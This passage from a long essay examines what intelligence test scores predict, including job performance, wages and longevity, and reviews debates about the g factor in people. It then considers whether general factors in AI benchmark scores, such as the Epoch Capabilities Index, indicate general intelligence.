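Military tests in the other Nordic countries give similar results. Wahlkrantz and Melin report correlations of 0.84, 0.72 and 0.90 between first and second scores on the three Norwegian subtests. The Danish army's test correlates at 0.82 with the Wechsler adult scale, and its correlation with educational level has stayed at about 0.55, even though average scores rose for decades and then stopped rising.

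Rankings become less trustworthy when people have had very different training. Suppose a score is the sum of ability and an unrelated gain from training, and ability has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the gain varies little, with a standard deviation of 3, the score correlates at 0.98 with ability. If it varies as much as ability does, the correlation falls to 0.71, and many people will rank above others who are more able. This is probably why a few minutes of instruction changed the ranking so much in Tanzania, and why employers should be wary of comparing one applicant's first attempt with another's third.

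People with similar schooling can still differ in training, because some parents read to their children or buy them puzzle books and others don't. If these differences last, they will also produce a stable ranking, so a high retest correlation does not prove that a test measures ability alone. A Norwegian conscript's score is still fairly informative when compared with the scores of other conscripts born in the same year, but much less so when compared with his father's, because the two men grew up with different schools, vocabulary and reasons to do mental arithmetic.

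## What test scores predict at work and outside it

A stable ranking of conscripts or job applicants is useful only if it helps to predict what they will do later. If tests cover only the skills that a society pays for, scores should predict success at work and little else. They should predict that success less well in economies that reward other things.

### Validity coefficients and range restriction

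Suppose an employer tests its workers and asks supervisors to rate them. Psychologists call the correlation between scores and ratings a validity coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, someone who scores one standard deviation above the average on the test will typically get a rating half a standard deviation above the average rating.

The raw coefficient is usually too low, for two reasons. Supervisors disagree about the same worker, and this noise weakens the correlation. The other reason is range restriction: an employer hires only some applicants, and their scores tend to be more alike than those of everyone who applied. Height similarly says little about who is the best player in a professional basketball team, because all the short people have already dropped out. Researchers usually correct for the noise first and then for the narrower range:

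r = raw coefficient ÷ √(reliability of the ratings)

corrected coefficient = r × U ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. Suppose the raw coefficient is 0.20 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.60. The first correction gives 0.26. If the applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the employees' scores have one of 10, U is 1.5 and the second correction gives 0.37. If the employees' standard deviation is 14 instead, the second correction gives only 0.28. The corrected coefficient therefore depends heavily on U, which many studies do not record.

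### The dispute over 0.51

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the corrected correlation between intelligence test scores and overall job performance at 0.51, which ranked these tests among the best ways to choose employees. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67% of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half at work. At 0.31 the share is about 60%, compared with 50% if scores and performance were unrelated.

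Almost all of the revision concerns U. Researchers had usually taken an average U from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. In those few studies, however, applicants took the test before the employer chose among them. The same team explains in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that about 80% of studies test people who already have the job and who probably got it in some other way, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also test well. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between two such different methods was about 0.50. Even at that correlation, the standard deviation stays at 90% or more of its original size unless the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten. If the employer instead picks the top half by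 test score, it drops to 60%. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction for range in their estimate for intelligence tests.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that this was a guess when real figures were available. Most of the data came from a test battery that American employment offices used, and its manual gives the standard deviation for every sample. Hunter had compared these with the figure for the whole workforce and found that the employees' scores were only about two-thirds as spread out. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that if studies of current employees had less range restriction, their raw coefficients should be higher than those from studies of applicants. In an earlier analysis of clerical jobs, the two were nearly the same,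 at 0.21 and 0.23.

This is a good argument for some correction but not for the full one, because applicants for a particular job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that applicants' scores have about 10% less spread, and would accept a correction that allows for this. Applying the formula above to 0.31 with that allowance gives about 0.40, roughly halfway between the two published estimates.

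More recent data give lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. Sackett's team suggests the figures are lower because employers now give teamwork more weight when judging performance and fewer of the jobs studied are in manufacturing. Defenders of the older estimate reply that work has become more complex, and *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* cites evidence that scores predict performance better in complex jobs. Ones and Viswesvaran also suspect that many recent studies were meant to promote newer selection methods, which could make the studies unrepresentative.

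Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, offer an explanation that could partly reconcile the two sides. They analysed 649 coefficients from four periods and found that they fell steeply, which they attribute to rising education. Applicants for a given occupation have become more alike in ability, partly because employers use degrees as a rough substitute for a test. If so, reasoning may matter as much to the work as before, but it distinguishes less well between applicants who have already been selected by education.

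The dispute was still open in 2025, when six critics of the revision published a joint reply, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). According to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of tests for students of medicine and related subjects, Sackett's side would raise a raw coefficient by 0 to 30%, while the critics would raise it by 30% to more than 70%.

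### Doing the work and pleasing the boss

Most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which also reflect how helpful or agreeable someone is. Military researchers have sometimes used hands-on tests instead, in which a soldier might repair a broken radio while an observer ticks off each step. Cucina and Hayes calculated from older studies that intelligence scores correlated at 0.49 with hands-on performance and at 0.27 with ratings, after correcting for measurement error but not for restricted range.

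The scores predicted performance on hands-on tests of job tasks better than they predicted supervisors' opinions, which are closer to what an employer rewards. This complicates the value claim. However, some people may do well on both kinds of test because they are used to working while an examiner watches. Sackett and colleagues also point out that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest, which may not be what they do on a typical day.

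The revised figures give some support to Stephen's remark that employers hire people who meet a list of requirements. The best predictors are now mostly specific to the job. The strongest, at 0.42, is the structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions. When Sackett and colleagues combined six selection methods, leaving out the intelligence test lowered the overall coefficient only from 0.61 to 0.56. But Cucina and Hayes found that tests of job knowledge correlate at about 0.50 with intelligence tests, so an employer who prefers job knowledge tests is still partly selecting for intelligence scores.

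### The same skill at different prices

Pay is a more direct measure of what an economy rewards. *Returns to skills around the world* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2014) used a survey from 2011 and 2012 that tested adults in 23 countries on practical numeracy and literacy rather than IQ. Among full-time workers in mid-career, those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 18% more on average. The difference was 28% in the United States and 12 to 15% in eight countries, including all the Nordic ones.

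Differences in how wages are set could explain much of this variation. The returns were lower in countries with stronger unions, stricter job protection and larger public sectors, none of which makes arithmetic less useful at work. Nordic wages are also close together, so a small percentage increase in pay can move someone a long way up the wage ranking. Hanushek and colleagues found that skills had a relatively stronger effect on a worker's position in the wage distribution there. *Coping with Change* (2016), their later study of 32 countries, found higher returns where the economy had recently grown faster, which might mean that skilled people adapt better to change.

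How much employers pay for a skill also changes over time. Swedish conscripts took the army's tests and met a psychologist, who rated their teamwork and leadership. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) compared both results with later wages. Between 1992 and 2013, the wage return to the psychologist's rating roughly doubled, while the return to the test scores stayed fairly stable and then fell modestly. The return to the rating rose most in the private sector and among the best-paid. The fall in the return to test scores fits Hermo and colleagues' finding that reasoning and vocabulary both came to add less to pay. The trend may extend beyond Sweden. In an OECD chapter based on a survey from 2022 and 2023, Lassébie reports that numeracy, literacy and formal education had less influence on employment and wages than a decade earlier.

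The tests measure skills that all of these economies reward to some degree, which supports a weaker form of the claim that tests measure what societies value. But scores don't simply track what an economy rewards. Swedish employers came to pay much more for something the written tests did not cover, and countries pay very different amounts for similar skills.

### Childhood scores and length of life

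The strongest evidence that test scores predict more than economic outcomes comes from Scotland. On 1 June 1932, nearly every child in the country who had been born in 1921 took the same intelligence test at school. Decades later, Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary looked for 2,792 of these children, all from Aberdeen, and traced 2,230. Their 2001 article reported that a child who scored 15 points lower than another was 79% as likely to be alive at 76, and a child who scored 30 points lower was 63% as likely. Adjusting for overcrowding in the area around each school made no real difference to these results. Men who died on active service in the Second World War were an exception to the pattern, as they had relatively high scores.

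Scotland repeated the survey in 1947 with children born in 1936. Catherine Calvin and colleagues followed more than 65,000 of them until 2015 and published the results in 2017. Each additional standard deviation in the score at age 11 was associated with a 28% lower risk of dying from respiratory disease, a 25% lower risk from coronary heart disease and a 24% lower risk from stroke. The risk was 18% lower for smoking-related cancers but only about 4% lower for other cancers. The pattern was similar in women and men.

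People with higher test scores tend to live longer. Employers don't directly decide this, but money could still be the link, because high scorers tend to stay in school longer and get safer, better-paid jobs. When Calvin and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2011, controlling for childhood social class hardly changed the association between scores and survival. Controlling for adult social position reduced it by about a third, and controlling for education reduced it by about half. Schooling and work may well account for part of the effect, but these adjustments could exaggerate that part, because if ability helps people get an education, controlling for education also removes some of the effect of ability.

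Another explanation is that people who reason well look after their health better. In research that linked the 1932 survey to later health records, high scorers were no less likely to have started smoking, but more likely to have quit. That would also help explain why the scores were so weakly related to cancers that smoking doesn't cause.

The score might instead be a sign of good health. Illness or poor nutrition in early childhood could harm both the brain and the rest of the body, or some people's bodies might work better overall. In 2005 Deary and Geoff Der reported on 898 people in the west of Scotland whose reaction times they had measured at about age 56. Once they took reaction time into account, IQ no longer clearly predicted death. Pressing a button quickly needs no schooling, so the result fits the idea that the score reflects general health, although early disease may have slowed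 some people by that age. In a later analysis of twins from three countries, genes accounted for most of the link between IQ and death. But genes could affect the heart and the brain separately, or affect how well someone understands a doctor's advice.

If reasoning helps people avoid danger and manage illness, Gottfredson has a good case that it is useful in almost everything they do. But if a test score is mainly a sign of a healthy body, it can predict a long life even if intelligence does nothing to prolong it. Either way, the scores predict something other than what employers want.

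### *Griggs v. Duke Power* and circular prediction

A famous American court case illustrates a further problem with predictions of pay and status. Until 1965, the electricity company Duke Power openly confined Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began to require new employees in the other departments to pass two tests as well as have a high school diploma. One was the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test, and the other covered mechanical comprehension. The company soon let current workers without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing both tests.

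Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in their favour. The company had adopted its requirements without properly studying whether they were related to job performance. Workers who had entered the better departments earlier, without a diploma or a test, were still doing satisfactory work and being promoted. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

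A researcher who visited such a plant ten years later might find that high scorers earn more. The finding would be true, but the company could have produced it by giving high scorers the better jobs. If the managers had assigned those jobs by coin toss instead, the coin tosses would also predict pay.

Schools can produce the same effect less visibly. They select pupils with tests, or with exams that require similar skills, and employers then ask for the qualifications. Even *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, which defends the tests, describes both intelligence and achievement tests as measures of acquired knowledge and skill. Hanushek and colleagues cite an American estimate that a third to a half of the full return to higher achievement comes through further schooling. Some of that return must come from what people learned there, but admission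 itself may also raise their pay.

### Separating selection from ability

Selection strengthens the correlation between test scores and pay across a whole economy, because it sends high scorers to better jobs. Within any one job, it usually weakens the correlation between scores and performance, because the people hired have a narrower range of scores (range restriction). Circularity is therefore a serious objection to studies of income and status, but a much weaker one to studies of how well people do the same job. It could still matter in those studies if supervisors know the scores or favour workers with an education like their own.

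A clean test of whether scores predict performance requires an organization to ignore them when it decides whom to take. The US Army Air Forces did this in 1943, when they let more than 1,000 candidates begin pilot training however badly they had done on the selection tests. The psychologist Robert Thorndike reported that the combined score correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the top 13%, the only candidates a strict standard would have admitted, the correlation was 0.18. The scores clearly predicted success even though they had not been used to select the candidates. However, the tests covered coordination and knowledge of flying as well as reasoning, so the result does not show how well an intelligence test alone would have predicted success.

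Economists can sometimes use changes in the law instead. Hanushek and colleagues looked at skill differences that arose because some people had to stay in school longer, and found even larger wage returns to skill than in their simple comparisons. This makes it less likely that skilled people earn more only because of their family background or some other advantage. But longer schooling also gives people better qualifications, so employers may have been paying for those.

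In a more decisive study, employers would hire people from the whole range of test scores without telling supervisors the scores, and researchers would judge the work by objective measures such as errors or output. The people hired would also need to have different amounts of schooling, because requiring a degree already screens out many people with low scores.

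## Whether a general ability exists: correlations in people and in AI models

Candidates with high total scores did better in the Air Forces' pilot training, but this doesn't show that one general ability produced their scores. A total score across many unrelated skills would also predict success if flying needs many of those skills. The main evidence for a general ability is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Psychologists have disagreed about its cause since Spearman's work in 1904.

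### How psychologists calculate g

The calculation starts with a table of correlations. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A researcher looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum is the first principal component, and its eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, counting the variance of one test as 1. For k tests that all correlate at r:

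first eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1) × r = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of it. The other three components account for 12.5% each. If the tests were unrelated, each component would account for 25%. Each test's correlation with the first component, called its g loading, is √(2.5 ÷ 4) = 0.79.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries. Small differences between such figures mean little, because the figures depend on the number of tests and the method. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 give a first component of 55%, although they are as closely related as the four tests above. Some researchers use factor analysis, which excludes the variance specific to each test and would give 50% in both cases.

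### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a table like this can arise when no general ability exists. Imagine that the mind consists of 1,600 small, independent processes, so that a person who is good at one is no more likely than anyone else to be good at another. Each test draws at random on half of them, and the score is the sum of how well those 800 processes work. Any two tests will share about 400 processes by chance, which gives the correlation between them:

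correlation = shared processes ÷ processes in each test = 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5

Four such tests produce the same table as before, so the first eigenvalue is again 2.5 and the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance. The component is still a real feature of the scores. It is roughly a count of how many of a person's processes work well, weighted toward those that several tests use. But no single ability makes people good at all four tests.

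Thomson's model can also explain why some tests have higher g loadings than others. If one test uses a share p of the processes and another uses a share q, they correlate at √(p × q), so tests that use 80% and 20% of the processes correlate at 0.4. A single general ability with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation. A difficult reasoning test could therefore have a high loading because it depends heavily on g or because it uses many processes, and the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

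Two newer theories explain the positive manifold differently. Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, holds that separate abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, a larger vocabulary makes explanations easier to understand, and understanding an explanation makes it easier to remember. The abilities become correlated even if they started out unrelated. If this is right, the correlations should be weaker in very young children, which researchers can test.

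Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model but does not treat all processes alike. Some, such as holding several things in mind at once, are needed in nearly every test, while others matter only for verbal or only for spatial problems. A weakness in a widely used process limits performance on many tests. According to all three theories, psychometric g, the calculated factor, exists but does not come from a single capacity. Krakauer repeats a related theory's comparison of psychometric g to an index that summarizes a system without causing anything in it.

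In Thomson's model, training a few processes improves scores only on the tests that use them, whereas under mutualism, improving one ability should gradually improve others. The schooling studies that found gains in particular skills fit Thomson's model fairly well, but they could also mean that a general ability exists and schooling doesn't change it much.

### The case for g

Different broad test batteries produce essentially the same general factor, g, which suggests that g is not just a by-product of the particular tests in a battery. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) calculated a separate factor from each of three batteries that the same people had taken. *Still just 1 g* (2008), which replicated the result with five batteries, described the three original factors as "completely correlated". A person who ranks high on the general factor of one broad battery will therefore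 rank high on that of another, even if the tests are quite different.

This is strong evidence that g does not depend on one publisher's choice of puzzles, but it doesn't refute Thomson. In his model, two batteries of ten tests would each draw on nearly all the processes, many of them several times, and their total scores would correlate at 0.91. The factors behind those totals would correlate almost perfectly once researchers removed what was specific to each test.

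The batteries could also agree because Western psychologists made them for people with a Western education. For *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham therefore looked for g where it seemed least likely to appear, in existing mental test data from non-Western countries that had not industrialized. Warne summarizes the results in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of RIOT IQ, a company that sells an intelligence test. Warne and Burningham found 97 usable data sets, covering 50,103 people from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. In 71 of these, the first analysis produced a single factor. In another 23, it produced several correlated factors, and a second analysis of those yielded a general factor. Only three data sets had no general factor. Where one did appear, it was about as strong as in Western samples.

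Utah Valley University, which publicized the study, points out that other researchers had collected the data, using both traditional and nontraditional tasks. Test makers are therefore unlikely to have selected all these tasks for their correlations, as Terman did. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports a similar result from 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations were positive and large.

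Kaufman's suggestion that schooling makes these skills develop together is harder to rule out. People in non-industrialized countries have often been to school, and psychologists usually test them on skills that schools develop. Sternberg's herbal test in Kenya measured knowledge gained outside school, and scores on it didn't correlate with fluid reasoning. One small study can't outweigh 94 data sets, but it comes closer to the evidence a critic of g would want.

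The correlations refute one strong version of the claim that tests are narrow, which is that an overall score is just a total of unrelated skills. If it were, tests would not correlate so consistently in so many places. To this extent Stephen is wrong that humans have never been rated for general intelligence, because an IQ summarizes something that a wide range of mental tests have in common. But someone can accept all these results and still hold, as Thomson did, that no single ability causes them.

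A factor also covers only the tests that researchers include. Suppose they add a fifth test, perhaps of social skill, to the four that correlate at 0.5, and it correlates with none of them. The first eigenvalue remains 2.5, but the total variance is now 5, so the first component's share falls from 62.5% to 50%. The new test has a loading of zero, so the component contains no information about it. If the researchers then drop the test because it doesn't fit, the share returns to 62.5% and the battery looks more general, although it covers less.

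The original four tests cannot show whether such a fifth test exists. Even a perfect correlation between two batteries that both leave out creativity and social competence therefore would not test the breadth claim. Researchers would have to measure these qualities well, which is difficult, and then see whether they correlate with the abilities already tested.

### Whether mental ability is a quantity

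Principal components and factor analysis treat ability as a quantity, something people have in larger or smaller amounts. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists have assumed this hypothesis without testing it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up. A person can lay two sticks end to end and find a third that matches their combined length. No one has found an equivalent way to add amounts of reasoning ability.

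Ability might instead resemble the hardness of minerals on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Diamond is 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8, but diamond exceeds corundum by much more than corundum exceeds topaz. A high correlation between two tests can't settle whether their scores measure amounts or only ranks, because to calculate it the researcher has already treated the scores as numbers that can be added. Binet had the same worry when he wrote that his scale gave only a ranking.

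Defenders of g can reply that much of the case for it needs only a ranking. If researchers replace scores with ranks, people who rank high on one test will still tend to rank high on others. The Scottish children with higher scores still tended to live longer, whatever the distance between one score and the next. Defenders can also point to thermometers, which people used for generations before physicists could explain what equal steps on the temperature scale had in common. A useful ranking of people may likewise turn out later to reflect a quantity.

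This is a good defence of using the tests, and the thermometer offers some hope. But psychologists have not yet done the experiments and developed the theory for intelligence that physicists eventually did for temperature. Until they do, claims about how much more ability one person has than another need more care than claims about who has more. Publishers construct the IQ scale so that 130 is as far above 115 as 115 is above 100, but the two steps may not represent equal increases in ability.

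### AI models as test-takers

Researchers can do the same calculation with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed how 591 large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, scored on 12 benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% they considered typical for people.

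The benchmarks were more alike than the parts of an intelligence test, which probably inflated the figure, so Ilić and Gignac did not conclude that the models had more general intelligence than people do. They avoided calling the factor "artificial general intelligence", which they would expect to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. According to Krakauer, they preferred "artificial general achievement", since the results resembled crystallized knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later work has found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same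 thing.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, examined whether the factor changes as the technology changes. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

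Newer models do better at nearly everything, which by itself would make the benchmarks correlate. Krakauer therefore estimated the trend over time on each benchmark and analyzed only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were still positive, so a model that was good for its time at one kind of task tended to be good for its time at the others.

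In a separate analysis, Krakauer left out the science benchmark and divided the models into four generations:

| Release period | Number of models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last generation includes the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that AI had begun to specialize, and researchers should ask how many dimensions its abilities have instead of expecting them to merge into one.

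That may be right, but the fall from 92% to 64% is very weak evidence for it. The 64% figure comes from four models, and random numbers for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. In a single analysis of all 22 models with complete results, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

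Old benchmarks may also have contributed to the fall, in another case of range restriction. Once most leading models get nearly everything right, the differences that remain are small and mostly noise, so correlations shrink.

After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a further sign of specialization, with the general factor hiding trade-offs between skills. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative, and with five equally good tests it would leave an average of −0.25 even without trade-offs. Competition mathematics and science still correlated positively (0.59), as did arithmetic and programming (0.53), so there may be two smaller groups of skills beneath the general factor.

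### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to give AI models a single general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlated about as strongly as benchmarks from the same field. Epoch AI took this as a reason to combine them into a single score.

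A simple average wouldn't work, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and stop using those that have become too easy. The index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, therefore estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, compares this to chess websites that give ratings to puzzles as well as players. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the central equation:

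expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If α is 1, a model should score 73% when C exceeds D by one unit and 88% when C exceeds D by two. If the model that scored 88% then scores 50% on a newer benchmark, the newer benchmark must be two units harder than the old one. Models that have taken both benchmarks therefore put them on the same scale, and a chain of such overlaps allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test.

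The units are arbitrary, as they are for IQ. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The scores also depend on the other models and benchmarks in the data, much as an IQ depends on the norm group. Michell's objection applies here too. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly argues that the statistical model determines the size of each step on the index. A rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140, so a graph of the index can't by itself prove that progress is speeding up.

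In late 2026 the index had separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI calculates these by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimating a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. GPT-6 Astra therefore did as well in mathematics as expected of a model with an overall score of 170.

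These differences are modest, since 20 points separate GPT-5 from a model released about a year earlier. They are also about as large as the changes from updating the data. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points more than in Lee's comparison. By November, its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that better estimates the uncertainty in the scores, which matters when two models are only a few points apart.

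Some unevenness persists, however. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software than their overall scores implied, although their weakness in mathematics may have been shrinking. The software and mathematics scores can't show whether AI as a whole has improved faster in one field than the other, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

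People fit the index even less well than specialized models do. In the human results that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added, most people got nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles but scored close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models showed the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains that a single scale can't produce both patterns, so the lab used four: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

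The choice of four is tentative. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the statistical model converged on the same four scales only after the lab added assumptions, including that experts rank at least as high as generalists. The basic conflict between the two orders doesn't depend on those assumptions. The dimension on which AI models differ most from one another is evidently not the one that separates them from people, and a model could improve greatly on the first dimension and still fail at something most adults find easy.

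### What could make AI scores correlate

The positive manifold in AI could have different causes from the one in people. The simplest possible cause is that models improve on all benchmarks over time. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. If average scores on both rise by 15 points a year and a researcher pools equal numbers of models from five years, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.82, which is also the average correlation in Krakauer's data. Psychologists would get the same effect if they pooled children of different ages.

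Krakauer similarly corrected for release dates, and the remaining correlations averaged 0.71, so time can't be the whole explanation. But models released in the same month still differ in size and in the computing power used to train them. Epoch AI notes that this computing power correlates strongly with general capability. It helps cause good scores across tests, but it is hard to say whether having more of it is more like having a better brain or spending more years at school.

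Shared training data could also produce correlations. Developers train most of these models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and a model that has learned more from such a collection will do better at mathematics, programming and history. Kaufman explains the human positive manifold in a similar way, with schools in place of the internet. The models in these samples are also far from independent. Krakauer's 39 came mainly from six companies, and successive models from one company often share methods and data.

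Developers also work to improve their results on the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals will look at. People practise for intelligence tests too, but developers also redesign their models after seeing the scores. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, not yet too easy and widely used, so the value claim is true of this index by Epoch AI's own account. Developers have good reason to train for widely used benchmarks, so scores could rise together because companies are working on all of them at once.

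Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, just as Thomson's processes and a single general ability produce the same correlations in people.

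The same analysis gives a little evidence for the contingent view. The first component accounted for about half the variance. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at practical computer tasks from those that were better at vision and mathematics, and Claude models were at the practical end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If improving one ability raised all of them equally, this difference should not have appeared.

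The *ADELE technical blog* criticizes this approach, partly because the number of factors changes with the models and benchmarks that researchers choose. The blog also sees a contradiction in saying that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and yet are "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. The first criticism is sound, but the second confuses differences between models with differences between tasks. If every model is good at chemistry and equally bad at reading a clock, all of them are jagged, but clock reading contributes nothing to the factors because the models don't differ in it.

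For the same reason, a strong general factor among AI models doesn't show that any of them has general intelligence. Chess programs tested on openings, endgames and puzzles would produce a very strong factor, because the better programs would be better at all three, but none of them could write a letter. An AGI would need a wide range of abilities. One proposed score at least tries to cover that range by checking a model against the broad abilities of CHC theory.

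Epoch AI suggests a way to tell the deep case from the contingent one. Researchers could find an unusual ability that developers have not trained for, test many models on it and see whether the results correlate with the general component. A strong correlation would be hard to explain by separate efforts on each benchmark. However, outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. This is less difficult in studies of people, because researchers can at least ask them about their schooling.

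## Giving human intelligence tests to AI systems

Pritika Sanghi, a student at Monash University in Australia, and David Dowe, a computer scientist there, wrote an early test-taking program in only about 960 lines of code. Outsiders can't be sure what a modern AI model was trained on, but this program had no hidden training data. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) reports the program's scores on twelve tests, eight from a popular paperback and four from websites. The average was 96, compared with a supposed human average of about 100.

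The program looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, and then applied a fixed rule. For 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked whether the steps were equal and answered 19. Some questions ask for two letters that end one word and begin another, such as a word starting with "wi" and a word ending in "nt". For these, the program searched a list of 25,143 words until it found letters that made both words, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent".

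Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read. It couldn't handle picture puzzles and several other types, so on those they gave it the average mark for guessing, such as a fifth of a mark for a question with five options. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of the tests, but only 59, 60 and 84 on the other three. It did poorly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge.

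People who are good at number series tend to be good at many other mental tasks, so a short test can stand in for a much longer one. The program's skill at number series didn't come with any other skills. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that the experiment, which began as a small undergraduate project, was meant to show this. The result is not an argument against testing people, since people don't pass by matching keywords.

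Perhaps the program succeeded only because its makers knew what kinds of question to expect. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to enter a computer for a new set of intelligence tests. At the harder of two levels, they would not know the types of test beforehand. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that psychologists could find questions the program would fail. But the psychologists would be choosing questions because they were hard for current machines, and would have to choose new ones as machines improved. Websites choose tasks the same way when they ask visitors to read distorted letters, and nobody thinks that task measures intelligence.

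### An IQ without a norm group

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2025 that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ". According to TechCrunch's *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*, he called this "just a vibe or spiritual answer", so it would be unfair to treat it as a measurement. But other people have given AI models IQ tests and ranked the results, which raises the question of what an AI model's IQ score could mean.

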